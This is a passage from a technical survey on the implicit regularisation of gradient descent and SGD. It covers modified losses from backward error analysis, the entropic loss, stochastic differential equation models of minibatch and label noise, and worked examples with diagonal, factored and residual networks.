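Most of the proofs also use gradient flow. The exception is Dauber and colleagues, who analyze SGD with fixed steps, but on loss functions that no network produces. The gradient flow proofs don't rule out a penalty for real SGD, but one seems unlikely, because SGD with very small steps follows gradient flow closely, and a penalty that held at every small step size would have to reproduce the same ties, at least approximately. The theorems on neurons and matrices use the square loss, so they don't conflict with the maximum-margin results for classification. They also don't conflict with the kernel formula for very wide networks,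 where the weights move too little to switch a significant number of hidden units on or off for a given example.

### Penalties that depend on the data

The remaining option is to let the penalty depend on the training set. A trivial penalty then always works, since it can single out whatever weights training returns. Requiring the penalty to be smooth or convex does not rule out equally uninformative choices. Zhang and colleagues give the example $\|\theta - \theta^*\|^2$, where $\theta^*$ is the endpoint of training. This penalty is smooth and convex, but one has to train the network before writing it down.

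The form of the penalty is therefore a poor test. A better test is how much of the training run we must know to evaluate the penalty. The endpoint formula for a single linear hidden unit, with its reference point $a_\infty u_0$, depends on the data, but evaluating it requires only a few numbers that we can compute before training. Calculating the effective scales of Pesme and colleagues requires the loss curve of a finished run, though we can estimate their size in advance.

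The ReLU neuron is an intermediate case. In the three-point dataset, once $x_3$ switches off, the problem is ordinary linear regression on the other two examples, so training ends at the exact fit nearest to the weights at that moment. This describes the bias and explains why $\gamma$ matters, but using it requires knowing which examples switch off and what the weights are when they do. With three examples, that means solving one equation for the switching time, but with thousands of examples and many neurons, which can switch on again as well as off, tracking the switches would amount to simulating the training.

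Dauber and colleagues also require the penalty to narrow down the solutions far enough that any that remain would generalise, without further facts about the problem. A penalty can be easy to compute and still fail this test. Corrections to the training loss for finite step sizes also depend on the data, but one can evaluate them at any given weights from the gradients there, without knowing where training will end.

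## Corrections to the loss for finite steps and minibatches

A gradient descent step moves in a straight line, in the direction of steepest descent at its starting point, while gradient flow changes direction continuously as the gradient changes. The two paths therefore separate a little at every step. Backward error analysis, a standard method in numerical analysis, describes this gap by finding a differential equation, slightly different from gradient flow, that the steps follow more closely. For gradient descent, the new equation is gradient flow on a modified loss, which is the original loss plus one extra term. One can write this term down for any network with a smooth loss, including networks for which no fixed penalty exists.

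### One step of gradient descent

Let $g = \nabla L(w)$ be the gradient and $H$ the Hessian. Under gradient flow the weights have velocity $-g$ and acceleration $Hg$, so after time $\eta$

$$w(\eta) = w - \eta g + \frac{\eta^2}{2} Hg + O(\eta^3).$$

A gradient descent step gives exactly $w - \eta g$, so the mismatch is $\frac{\eta^2}{2}Hg$ to leading order. Now run the flow on $L + \eta R$ for some function $R$. This adds $-\eta^2\nabla R$ to the expansion, which cancels the mismatch if $\nabla R = \frac12 Hg$. Such an $R$ exists because the gradient of $\|\nabla L\|^2$ is $2Hg$. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, used this argument to derive the modified loss

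$$\tilde L(w) = L(w) + \frac{\eta}{4}\,\|\nabla L(w)\|^2 .$$

One step of gradient descent differs from gradient flow on $\tilde L$ by order $\eta^3$, compared with order $\eta^2$ for gradient flow on $L$. Barrett and Dherin call the effect of the extra term in $\tilde L$ implicit gradient regularization, because it penalises paths through steep parts of the loss surface.

For linear regression on the single data point $x = (1,2)$, $y = 5$, the squared gradient is $10L$, so $\tilde L = (1 + 2.5\eta)L$ and the correction changes only the speed of gradient flow. At $\eta = 0.1$ the factor is 1.25, while matching the actual step exactly would require 1.386. Over the time of one step, gradient flow on $L$ leaves 61% of the prediction error and gradient flow on $\tilde L$ leaves 54%, compared with 50% for the step itself.

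In a model with a product of weights, it also changes the endpoint. Barrett and Dherin study $f(x) = abx$ with one data point, for which

$$\tilde L(a,b) = L(a,b)\left(1 + \frac{\eta}{2}\,x^2(a^2+b^2)\right).$$

The exact fits form the hyperbola $ab = y/x$, and the correction favours paths toward the points on it where $a^2+b^2$ is smallest. For example, with $x = y = 1$ and a start at $(2, 0)$, gradient flow on $L$ ends with $a^2+b^2 \approx 4.47$, while gradient descent with $\eta = 0.1$ ends at 4.42. Gradient flow on $\tilde L$ ends at 4.44, so the correction accounts for about two thirds of the difference between gradient flow on $L$ and gradient descent. With $\eta = 0.4$, gradient descent ends at 3.65.

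The correction is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so $L$ and $\tilde L$ are equal at every exact fit, and the correction can't rank exact fits as a penalty does. It affects which exact fit gradient descent reaches only by changing the path. It also doesn't help gradient descent escape local minima, since Barrett and Dherin show that every local minimum of $L$ is also a local minimum of $\tilde L$.

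In experiments with small networks on MNIST and residual networks on CIFAR-10, larger steps led to smaller gradients, flatter solutions and higher test accuracy. Changing the step size has other effects too, so a control experiment added the squared gradient to the loss explicitly. This also raised the test accuracy of a residual network on CIFAR-10. The result shows that the penalty can help, but not how much of the benefit of large steps comes from it.

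### One pass through shuffled minibatches

In practice, SGD usually shuffles the training set and uses each example once per epoch. Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extended the analysis to this case. Suppose an epoch consists of $K$ minibatches with losses $L_1, \dots, L_K$, gradients $g_k$ and Hessians $H_k$. Expanding all the updates around the starting point $w_0$ gives

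$$w_K = w_0 - \eta\sum_k g_k + \eta^2 \sum_{j}\sum_{i<j} H_j\, g_i + O(K^3\eta^3).$$

The double sum appears because each update moves the weights and so changes the gradients of later minibatches. Its value depends on the order of the minibatches. Over all possible orders, minibatch $i$ comes before minibatch $j$ half of the time, so the average of the double sum is

$$\frac12\sum_{i\ne j} H_j\, g_i = \frac{K^2}{2}Hg - \frac12\sum_k H_k\, g_k .$$

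Gradient flow on $L$ for the same time, $K\eta$, also produces the $Hg$ term. What remains is $-\frac{\eta^2}{4}\nabla\sum_k\|g_k\|^2$, and the modified loss that accounts for it is

$$\tilde L_{\text{SGD}}(w) = L(w) + \frac{\eta}{4K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\|\nabla L_k(w)\|^2 .$$

The penalty now falls on the gradients of the minibatches instead of the gradient of their average. Averaging over how the examples are divided into minibatches splits it in two:

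$$L(w) + \frac{\eta}{4}\|\nabla L(w)\|^2 + \frac{n-B}{n-1}\,\frac{\eta}{4B}\,\Gamma(w), \qquad \Gamma(w) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|\nabla\ell_i(w) - \nabla L(w)\|^2 .$$

The squared gradient of $L$ is the correction for full-batch gradient descent. $\Gamma$ measures how much the gradient varies from example to example, and its coefficient is proportional to $\eta/B$ when the batches are much smaller than the training set.

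We can check the formula on a model with one weight $w$ and two training examples, whose losses are $\ell_1 = \frac12 w^2$ and $\ell_2 = 2(w-1)^2$. No value of $w$ minimizes both losses, and their average is lowest at $w = 0.8$. If SGD uses each example once per epoch in random order, the expected value of $w$ at the end of an epoch converges to $(4-2\eta)/(5-4\eta)$. For $\eta = 0.1$ this is 0.826, close to the minimum of $\tilde L_{\text{SGD}}$ at 0.821. The penalty shifts the minimum from 0.8 toward 1 because the second loss has greater curvature, so moving toward 1 shrinks its gradient faster than it increases the gradient of the first.

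In this example the correction moves the minimum, but it can't when some weights fit every example exactly, because every minibatch gradient is zero at those weights. $L$ and $\tilde L_{\text{SGD}}$ then have the same global minima, as Smith and colleagues note. So for interpolating networks the minibatch correction, like the full-batch one, only affects the path training takes. It can favor some minima of $L$ over others only if the examples' gradients still differ there, for instance because of noise in the labels.

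The formula describes the average over minibatch orders, and a single run can differ from it. But Smith and colleagues found that running one epoch in any order and then another in the reverse order follows the modified loss without averaging.

For a fixed order there is a further difficulty, because $H_j g_i$ is generally not the gradient of any function. Averaging avoids this by pairing it with $H_i g_j$, and the sum of the two is the gradient of $g_i^\top g_j$. Rosca and Deisenroth (2023), in *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent*, instead hold the earlier gradient fixed at its starting value. With $\bar L$ the average loss of two consecutive minibatches, they obtain

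$$\bar L(w) + \frac{\eta}{2}\|\nabla\bar L(w)\|^2 - \frac{\eta}{2}\,\nabla L_2(w)^\top\nabla L_1(w_0).$$

The last term favours weights at which the second gradient points in the same direction as the gradient from the first step. This loss accounts for the actual order of the minibatches, but it applies only to those two steps because it contains $w_0$.

### Tests on image classifiers

Smith and colleagues tested their correction on a Wide-ResNet, a type of convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10 for 6,400 epochs with minibatches of 32. Test accuracy was highest at a step size of $2^{-6}$, 16 times the step size that gave the highest training accuracy. They then fixed the step size at $2^{-9}$ and added the minibatch penalty explicitly, with an adjustable coefficient in place of $\eta$. The best coefficient was also $2^{-6}$. With this penalty in the loss, training and test accuracy peaked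 at the same step size, $2^{-8}$, so most of the benefit of large steps disappeared.

They also compared SGD with a variant that takes several small steps on each minibatch before moving to the next. To leading order, 16 steps of size $\eta/16$ on one minibatch have the same effect as one step of size $\eta$, including the same noise, but the implicit penalty is 16 times weaker. With a fixed number of epochs and the best step size for each method, test accuracy was 93.5% for ordinary SGD and 88.8% for the 16-step variant. If the benefit of SGD came only from the strength of its noise, the two methods should have performed about equally.

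These results are better than the derivation would suggest, because the expansion assumes that $K\eta$ is small. An epoch of CIFAR-10 at batch size 32 has about 1,560 steps, so $K\eta$ is about 24 at $\eta = 2^{-6}$. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. Their experiments are evidence that the penalty is useful at practical step sizes, but they don't show that the weights follow the predicted path.

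The informal *Notes on "SGD Implicitly Regularizes Generalization Error"* give one reason why low gradient variance might help on new data. If the current weights are independent of the training examples, then to leading order a gradient step lowers the expected training loss by more than the expected test loss. The difference is $\eta/n$ times the variance of the per-example gradients, so the step widens the gap less when that variance is small. The calculation no longer applies after the first epoch, because the weights then depend on the training examples.

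### The entropic loss

Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, define a similar modified loss without reference to epochs. They apply the correction for one gradient descent step to a single minibatch loss $L_{\mathcal B}$ and then average over minibatches:

$$F(w) = L(w) + \frac{\eta}{4}\,\mathbb E_{\mathcal B}\|\nabla L_{\mathcal B}(w)\|^2 = L(w) + \frac{\eta}{4}\|\nabla L(w)\|^2 + \frac{\eta}{4B}\,\Gamma(w).$$

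The equality assumes that the examples are independent, and $L$ and $\Gamma$ are now averages over the distribution they are drawn from. The name for $F$, the entropic loss, comes from an analogy with thermodynamics.

This argument has a gap when minibatches are independent. The average SGD step is then exactly $-\eta\nabla L$, the same as the full-batch step, so the gradient variance has no effect on the average weights after one step. *Modified Equations for Stochastic Optimization* (2025) gives a stochastic differential equation that matches SGD to second order. Its drift term contains only the full-batch correction, and minibatch noise enters through the diffusion term. Over many steps, diffusion can still produce systematic motion, because noise repeatedly pushes the weights off the floor of a curved valley and the gradient returns them to a slightly different place. Whether that motion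 decreases $F$ depends on the problem.

Where the entropic loss does apply, it breaks a conservation law of gradient flow, which keeps the difference between the layers' squared norms at its initial value. Multiplying one layer of a ReLU network by $c$ and dividing the next by $c$ leaves the function, and therefore $L$, unchanged. But it divides the first layer's gradients by $c$ and multiplies the next layer's by $c$, and the entropic term is smallest when the two layers have equal expected squared gradients. Ziyin and colleagues prove that, without weight decay, this balance holds between all layers at every local minimum of $F$.

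They also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and found that its gradients grew when they lowered the step size after 100 epochs, as one would expect if large steps had been suppressing them. They write that only the entropic loss can explain this. That seems too strong, since large steps also keep training out of sharp regions where gradients tend to be large.

### Learning the identity function

*Learning the identity* (Arditi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests the entropic loss on a task simple enough to solve by hand. The network has two linear residual layers, each of which adds its input to its output, so a layer with trainable matrix $V$ multiplies its input by $W = I + V$. The labels are $y = x + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise, and SGD draws fresh examples at every step. The best possible function is the identity, which the network computes when both $V$ matrices are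 zero.

In one dimension the network computes $w_2w_1x$, and with standard normal inputs and noise the expected squared error is $(w_2w_1-1)^2 + 1$. Every pair with $w_2w_1 = 1$ is equally good, so gradient flow would stop wherever it reached this hyperbola. The individual examples still have nonzero gradients there. With loss $\ell = (y - w_2w_1x)^2$, the error on the hyperbola is just $\varepsilon$, and

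$$\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial w_1} = -2\varepsilon w_2x, \qquad \frac{\partial\ell}{\partial w_2} = -2\varepsilon w_1x, \qquad \mathbb E\|\nabla\ell\|^2 = 4\left(w^2 + \frac{1}{w^2}\right),$$

where $w = w_1$. The expected squared gradient is 17 at $w = 2$ and reaches its minimum of 8 at $w = \pm1$. In simulations with $\eta = 0.01$ and one example per step, SGD fell quickly onto the hyperbola and then drifted along it to $(1,1)$ or $(-1,-1)$, depending on where it started.

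The drift is much slower than the fall. Near the hyperbola, the weights halve their distance from it in 17 steps or fewer, but gradient flow on $F$ takes the equivalent of about 1,700 steps to halve the imbalance $w_1^2 - w_2^2$. An exact calculation of how SGD shrinks the imbalance gives the same rate, so the gap in the derivation does no harm in this example.

With $d$ inputs, let the noise have variances $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d$ in different directions, with an average of 1. The exact solutions are all the pairs with $W_2W_1 = I$. On this set, the entropic term is proportional to

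$$\operatorname{tr} G + \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma\, G^{-1}), \qquad G = W_1^\top W_1,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the noise. A direction that $W_1$ stretches by a factor $s$ and that has noise variance $\lambda$ contributes $s^2 + \lambda/s^2$, which is smallest at $s = \lambda^{1/4}$. The singular values of the first layer should therefore be the fourth roots of the noise variances. For variances of 0.25 and 1.75, they are about 0.71 and 1.15. The second layer undoes the stretching. The prediction leaves one thing open, since rotating the hidden units doesn't change the entropic term.

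Trained networks matched the prediction closely. With 16 inputs, the average singular values over five runs lay along the fourth-root curve, and they varied so little that the error bars were smaller than the plotted points. Weight decay on the $V$ matrices pulled the singular values toward 1, by amounts that agreed with a quartic equation derived from $F$ plus the penalty. According to that equation, no finite amount of weight decay makes them exactly 1 when the noise variances differ. Experiments on networks with three to five layers also agreed with the theory, which predicts that only the first and last layers depend on the noise variances and that each layer in between is a multiple of a rotation.

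These solutions are not always flat. For variances of 0.02 and 1.98, the predicted solution has a total curvature (the trace of the Hessian) 2.3 times the minimum among exact solutions. With equal variances, the predicted solutions are among the flattest. Ziyin and colleagues conclude from a more general version of this calculation that SGD has no built-in preference for flat minima. Barrett and Dherin's finding that larger steps led to flatter solutions may therefore reflect the tasks they used as well as the optimiser.

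Arditi and colleagues then changed only the parametrisation, writing each residual matrix as a product, $V = AC$, of two trainable square matrices. The network can represent the same functions as before, but the gradient for $A$ now contains $C$ as a factor, and the gradient for $C$ contains $A$. If all the factors are zero, every example has a zero gradient, whatever its noise. The entropic term is then zero, and it is nonzero at every other exact solution, so the theory predicts that the residual matrices will shrink to zero even without weight decay.

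They trained both versions from the same nonzero residual matrices for 800,000 steps. The table gives the size of what the residual branches add to the signal, relative to the input and summed over both layers:

| Activation | Noise variances | Direct $V$ | Factored $V = AC$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Equal | 0.915 | 0.0016 |
| Linear | Unequal | 1.203 | 0.0016 |
| ReLU | Equal | 0.868 | 0.0028 |
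| ReLU | Unequal | 0.805 | 0.0030 |

The ReLU networks behaved the same way, although the derivation doesn't cover them. All the networks in the table learned the identity to within 1%, so the choice that the entropic loss predicts has almost no effect on their outputs. The experiments are therefore strong evidence about how SGD divides a function between layers, but they don't test whether the entropic term favours functions that generalise.

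The prediction fails in one of Arditi and colleagues' experiments. When the inputs also have unequal variances, along axes at 45 degrees to those of the noise, the learned $G$ differs noticeably from the minimiser of the entropic loss. The discrepancy grows as the variances become more unequal, and it remains at smaller step sizes, so the missing terms of higher order in $\eta$ probably don't explain it. The gap in the derivation for independent minibatches might explain it, but Arditi and colleagues don't determine the cause.

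### How far the correction can be trusted

The single regression point shows how small the steps have to be. The factor by which one must multiply $L$ to match gradient descent exactly is

$$1 + \frac{z}{2} + \frac{z^2}{3} + \frac{z^3}{4} + \cdots, \qquad z = 5\eta .$$

The modified loss keeps only the first two terms of a series in $z$, the step size times the sharpness of the loss. The series diverges for $z > 1$, although gradient descent converges until $z$ reaches 2. Real training often takes steps too large for the expansion, and *Rod Flow* (2026) adapts backward error analysis to describe training near the stability limit. Barrett and Dherin cite a general bound on the step size, but they could not calculate it for a network.

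Adding more terms doesn't solve the problem, even for small steps, because the correction of order $\eta^2$ is generally not the gradient of any function. One can therefore improve the differential equation but not the modified loss. *Modified Loss of Momentum Gradient Descent* (2025) reports the same obstacle for full-batch gradient descent with momentum. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) uses the same method to derive corrected equations for Adam and the related optimiser RMSProp.

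Errors also build up over a run. *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023) points out that one can use the same modified flow over many steps, although it is constructed to match only one. Each step adds an error of order $\eta^3$, and a fixed training time takes a number of steps proportional to $1/\eta$, so the total error is of order $\eta^2$, compared with order $\eta$ without the correction. But the constant factor in this error can grow exponentially with the training time, because nearby paths separate wherever the loss surface curves downward.

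The closed form this work supplies is a modified loss, whose values depend on the data through the gradients. Rudoler and colleagues also recover the full-batch term from observed training steps. In the identity task, one can find where training ends without following the flow. The minima of $L$ form a known set on which the correction varies, and minimising the correction there gives the singular values from the noise variances alone. For most networks, nobody can describe the set of minima well enough to repeat that calculation.

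## Where gradient noise carries the weights in the long run

Minibatch noise averages to zero at every step, but over many steps it can still move the weights a long way. To study this, researchers usually replace SGD with a stochastic differential equation (SDE), which is gradient flow with random kicks:

$$dw = -\nabla L(w)\,dt + \sqrt{T\,C(w)}\;dW_t, \qquad T = \frac{\eta}{B}.$$

Here $W_t$ is Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk, and $C(w)$ is the covariance matrix of the individual examples' gradients at $w$. Over one SGD step, which takes time $\eta$, the random term has covariance $\eta^2C/B$, the same as the minibatch noise.

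The equation assumes that minibatches are drawn independently rather than by shuffling, that the noise is Gaussian, which is doubtful for small batches, and that neither the gradient nor $C$ changes much within a step. If these assumptions hold, the step size and batch size affect the path only through their ratio. Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, found some support for this when they trained a small network on 1,000 MNIST images. The batch size with the best test accuracy was proportional to the step size over two orders of magnitude.

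### When the weights follow a Boltzmann distribution

If training runs long enough, the probability distribution of the weights may stop changing. For one weight with noise variance $c(w)$, this stationary distribution has a formula, which Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2023), in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, use as their starting point:

$$p(w) \propto \frac{1}{c(w)}\exp\left(-\frac{2}{T}\int^w \frac{L'(s)}{c(s)}\,ds\right).$$

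If $c$ is constant, this becomes $e^{-2L(w)/(cT)}$, or $e^{-L/T}$ once $T$ absorbs the constant. Physicists call this a Boltzmann distribution. It would be an ideal description of SGD's bias, since the loss alone would determine the probability of every solution. With several weights, the formula also requires the noise to be equally strong in all directions. Apart from contrived exceptions, the formula fails unless both conditions hold.

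SGD violates both conditions. With the square loss, each example's gradient is its prediction error times $\nabla_w f(x_i;w)$, so the noise weakens as the errors shrink and disappears at an exact fit. The noise also acts only along directions that change at least one training prediction, so most directions in a heavily overparameterised network have no noise.

With the two losses from the last section, $\ell_1 = \frac12w^2$ and $\ell_2 = 2(w-1)^2$, the weight spends more time where the noise is weaker. The average loss is lowest at $w = 0.8$, and the noise variance is $c(w) = (4-3w)^2/4$, which falls as $w$ rises toward $4/3$. With $\eta = 0.1$ and one randomly drawn example per step, the average weight is exactly 0.8, but the SDE's stationary density peaks at 0.844, and the weight is above 0.8 about 56% of the time. The SDE is only approximate even in this simple example, because it gives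 $w > 1$ a probability of about 1%, although SGD that starts between 0 and 1 can never leave that interval.

johnswentworth (2021), in *SGD's Bias*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argued that SGD drifts toward regions of low noise in general. He rewrote the equation for the evolving probability density so that the noise contributes a drift of $-\frac{\eta}{2B}\nabla\cdot C(w)$. His analogy was a grain of pollen in unevenly heated water, which moves around quickly in the hot regions and lingers in the cold ones. Steven Byrnes objected in the comments that slower diffusion doesn't always have this effect. Air molecules move slowly through the gaps in a pile of rocks, yet the air there is no denser than in the rest of the room. He wondered whether it matters if one measures the noise where a random step starts or where it ends.

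johnswentworth replied with a random walk that leaves state $k$ at rate $\lambda_k$ and is equally likely to go up or down. In the steady state $p_k\lambda_k = p_{k-1}\lambda_{k-1}$, so the walk spends more time in the states it leaves slowly. Byrnes accepted this. It is also the right analogy for SGD, which computes its gradient before moving, so the noise depends on where the step starts. But "drift" is a misleading word for the effect, because the average step of SGD is still exactly $-\eta\nabla L$. In the two-loss example, adding the noise term to the gradient correctly moves the peak of the density to 0.844, while the mean remains 0.8. johnswentworth suspected that the bias favours modular models, but he said he had little theory or evidence for that.

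### Fluctuations around one minimum

Close to a minimum, one can treat the noise covariance as constant and the loss as quadratic, with Hessian $H$. If the loss curves upward in every direction, the stationary distribution is then Gaussian. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, give the equation for its covariance $\Sigma$:

$$\Sigma H + H\Sigma = \frac{\eta}{B}\,C .$$

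If the noise is equally strong in all directions, $C = cI$, then $\Sigma = \frac{\eta c}{2B}H^{-1}$, so the weights fluctuate most along the flattest directions. But if the errors at the minimum are independent label noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the square loss gives $C = \sigma^2H$ and $\Sigma = \frac{\eta\sigma^2}{2B}I$. The weights fluctuate equally in every direction because the noise is stronger in steeper directions. Mandt and colleagues also show that momentum changes the scale of $\Sigma$ but not its shape.

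The weights can also circulate around the minimum. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, credit this finding to Chaudhari and Soatto (2018), who showed that uneven noise can maintain a steady current even after the distribution has stopped changing. In the Gaussian case, the current vanishes only if $HC = CH$. Suppose, for instance, that

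$$H = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}, \qquad C = \begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\0.5&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The current then circles the minimum about once every $13/\eta$ steps. A stationary density therefore doesn't fully describe what SGD does in the long run, because the weights may be moving steadily through it.

The Gaussian formula requires an isolated minimum, but in an overparameterised network the weights that fit the training data exactly form a surface on which the loss is constant. Determining which of these solutions SGD favours requires following its movement along that surface.

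### Label noise and the trace of the Hessian

With clean labels and the square loss, the gradient noise disappears at an exact fit and SGD stops. Theorists therefore study label-noise SGD, which adds fresh noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to the labels at every step. The weights then keep fluctuating around the surface of exact fits, and these fluctuations slowly push them along it.

The cause is the curvature of the surrounding valley. On the surface the noise covariance is $\sigma^2H$, so the displacement $\delta$ from the surface has covariance $\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{2B}$ times the identity in the directions where the loss curves. Now expand the gradient at $w+\delta$. The term linear in $\delta$ averages to zero, but the quadratic term leaves an average gradient of

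$$\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{4B}\,\nabla \operatorname{tr} H(w).$$

The loss resists the part of this push that points off the surface, but nothing resists the part that points along it. Let $P(w)$ project onto the directions along the surface and let $\tau$ be $\eta^2$ times the number of steps. The limiting motion is

$$\frac{dw}{d\tau} = -\frac{\sigma^2}{4B}\,P(w)\,\nabla\operatorname{tr}H(w).$$

Label noise therefore moves the weights toward flatter exact fits.

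Blanc and colleagues (2020) proved a local version of this result, that label-noise SGD leaves an exact fit if nearby exact fits have a smaller sum of $\|\nabla_w f(x_i;w)\|^2$ over the training set. For the square loss, this sum is $n\operatorname{tr}H$. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021) proved that label-noise SGD approaches stationary points of the loss plus a penalty, which is about $\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{4B}\operatorname{tr}H$ for small steps. Li, Wang and Arora (2021) derived the limiting equation as $\eta$ goes to zero. They assume that the loss is smooth, that the exact fits form a smooth surface with positive curvature in every direction leading off it, and that gradient flow from the starting point reaches that surface.

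Their method also covers other kinds of noise, but the limit is then generally an SDE on the surface, and its drift need not lower the trace. The label-noise result relies on $C$ being proportional to $H$. With several outputs, that requires noise of equal variance on each, which helps explain why the network trained on the identity task didn't end at the flattest solutions when the variances differed.

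For diagonal networks, the trace gives an explicit penalty on functions. With $w_i = u_iv_i$, the trace at an exact fit is $\sum_i m_i(u_i^2+v_i^2)$, where $m_i$ is the mean square of input $i$. Its smallest value for given coefficients $w_i$ is $2\sum_i m_i|w_i|$. For the single data point $x = (1,2)$, $y = 5$, this penalty is proportional to $|w_1| + 4|w_2|$, which is 5 at $(5,0)$ and 10 at $(0,2.5)$. Label noise therefore eventually moves the coefficients to $(5,0)$, whereas gradient flow from a very small initialization ends near $(0,2.5)$. Both solutions are sparse, but on the new input $(2,-1)$ the first predicts 10 and the second predicts $-2.5$.

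The formula of Pesme and colleagues for the effective starting scale of a diagonal network points to the same penalty. Persistent label noise makes the area under the loss curve grow without limit, and the logarithm of each scale then falls in proportion to $m_i$. In this special case, where a modified version of SGD runs for a very long time, one can write down the penalty before training, and the starting scale no longer matters.

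### Noise balances the factors

For a single product $w = uv$, one can calculate the effect of noise exactly, without an SDE. Let $g$ be the gradient of the minibatch loss with respect to $w$. One step of SGD gives

$$u \to u - \eta g v, \qquad v \to v - \eta g u .$$

In $u^2 - v^2$ the terms proportional to $\eta$ cancel, which leaves

$$\frac{u^2-v^2}{2} \;\to\; \left(1-\eta^2g^2\right)\frac{u^2-v^2}{2}.$$

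SGD shrinks a quantity that gradient flow would keep constant, as it does with the conserved product in a diagonal network built from squares. Continuing noise therefore drives the factors toward $|u| = |v|$, unless the steps are very large. Near an exact fit with label noise and $x = 1$, the average of $g^2$ is about $\sigma^2/B$, and the imbalance shrinks at exactly the rate given by the limiting equation for the trace. This can be very slow, taking about 690,000 steps to halve the imbalance when $\eta = 0.01$, $\sigma = 0.1$ and $B = 1$.

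Ziyin and colleagues generalise this within the SDE to any loss that, as in a ReLU network, stays the same when one group of weights is multiplied by a factor and another is divided by it. The noise drives the two groups toward equal total gradient variance, much like the balance that the entropic loss predicts, but their norms need not be equal. In a two-layer ReLU network trained on noisy labels, the layers' gradient variances balanced, but their norms balanced only approximately.

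Artificial noise of equal strength in all directions instead makes the weights wander forever along the set of points with $uv = 1$, which is infinitely long. The Boltzmann density has an infinite integral in this case, so no stationary distribution of that form exists.

For a two-layer linear network with one input, any number of hidden units and loss $(wx-y)^2$, balance reduces the whole problem to the single coefficient $w = \sum_i u_iv_i$. Ziyin and colleagues then obtain the stationary distribution. If $x$ and $y$ are positively correlated, it is, for $w > 0$,

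$$p(w) \propto \frac{1}{w^{3/2}\,c(w)}\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2T}\int^w\frac{\mathbb E[x^2]\,s - \mathbb E[xy]}{s\,c(s)}\,ds\right), \qquad c(w) = \operatorname{Var}\big[x(wx-y)\big].$$

The formula simplifies if $x$ is always $1$ or $-1$ and $y = x + \varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ has variance $\sigma^2$. The best coefficient is then $w = 1$, and $c(w) = \sigma^2$. Writing $a = \eta\sigma^2/B$, we get a gamma distribution,

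$$p(w) \propto w^{\frac{1}{2a}-\frac32}\,e^{-w/(2a)},$$

with mean $1-a$ and variance $2a(1-a)$:

| $a$ | Most likely $w$ | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| 1 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If SGD trains $w$ directly, its long-run distribution on the same data is Gaussian with mean 1 and variance $a$, however large $a$ is. The product parametrisation adds a pull toward zero, and beyond $a = 1$ the network learns nothing. With $\sigma = 10$ and one example per step, $a$ reaches 1 at a step size of 0.01.

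Even this solution is not unique. If all the weights start at zero, they stay there, so any mixture of the gamma distribution and a point mass at zero is also stationary. For most other networks, nobody has solved the corresponding equation.

### Counting volume on the balanced set

Aladrah, Ballarin and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias as a Gauge correction*, look for a simpler formula, based on how much of the weight space corresponds to each function. For $w = uv$, let $\chi = (u^2-v^2)/2$. Changing variables gives

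$$du\,dv = \frac{dw\,d\chi}{u^2+v^2}.$$

Once noise has driven $\chi$ to zero, $u^2 + v^2 = 2|w|$. Two balanced pairs $(u,v)$ give each nonzero $w$, and each pair has weight $1/(2|w|)$, so the total weight of $w$ is $1/|w|$. With several coefficients, the negative logarithm of the total weight is $\sum_i\log|w_i|$ plus a constant, which favours sparse solutions.

The derivation assumes that $\chi$ relaxes while $w$ stays fixed. This is reasonable if the data determine $w$, since $w$ then hardly moves on average once training has fit the data. It is harder to defend when many values of $w$ fit the data, because label noise shifts $w$ along the surface of exact fits at a rate proportional to $\eta^2$, the same order in $\eta$ as the decay rate of $\chi$.

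The weight $1/|w|$ also isn't a probability distribution, since its integral diverges at zero. For small $a$, multiplying the Gaussian for direct training by $1/|w|$ gives a peak near $1-a$, whereas the exact gamma distribution for the product has its peak at $1-3a$. The volume factor correctly predicts a pull toward small coefficients, but not its strength.

The abstract of the first version announced a "closed form geometric correction in the stationary distribution". A later revision focuses on designing parametrisations that favour chosen solutions, and explicitly does not claim that SGD samples $w$ in proportion to the volume weight. Its main example parametrises each coefficient so that training favours $1$ and $-1$. With added label noise, SGD recovered 1,770 such coefficients from 1,062 measurements almost exactly in all ten runs, while ordinary regression failed. The tuning used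 the true coefficients, so the experiment shows that the designed bias can work but does not show that it could be tuned without knowing them.

### Simpler subnetworks and low rank

The collapse to $w = 0$ at high noise is an example of stochastic collapse. Near zero, with $u = v$, each step multiplies both factors by $1-\eta g$. Suppose this multiplier is 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Its average is 1.05, so the average gradient pushes the factors away from zero. But a step of 1.5 and a step of 0.6 together multiply them by $1.5 \times 0.6 = 0.9$, so in a typical run they shrink toward zero.

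Larger networks have many sets of weights that SGD can't leave once inside. A ReLU unit whose input and output weights are all zero receives no gradient, and two units with identical weights receive identical gradients. In both cases, the network behaves like a smaller one. According to Corlouer and colleagues, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that gradient noise can attract the weights to such sets, making neurons vanish or become redundant. Corlouer and colleagues also cite Wang and Jacot (2023), who showed that in deep linear networks SGD noise doesn't allow jumps from lower to higher rank, whereas noise of equal strength in all directions does.

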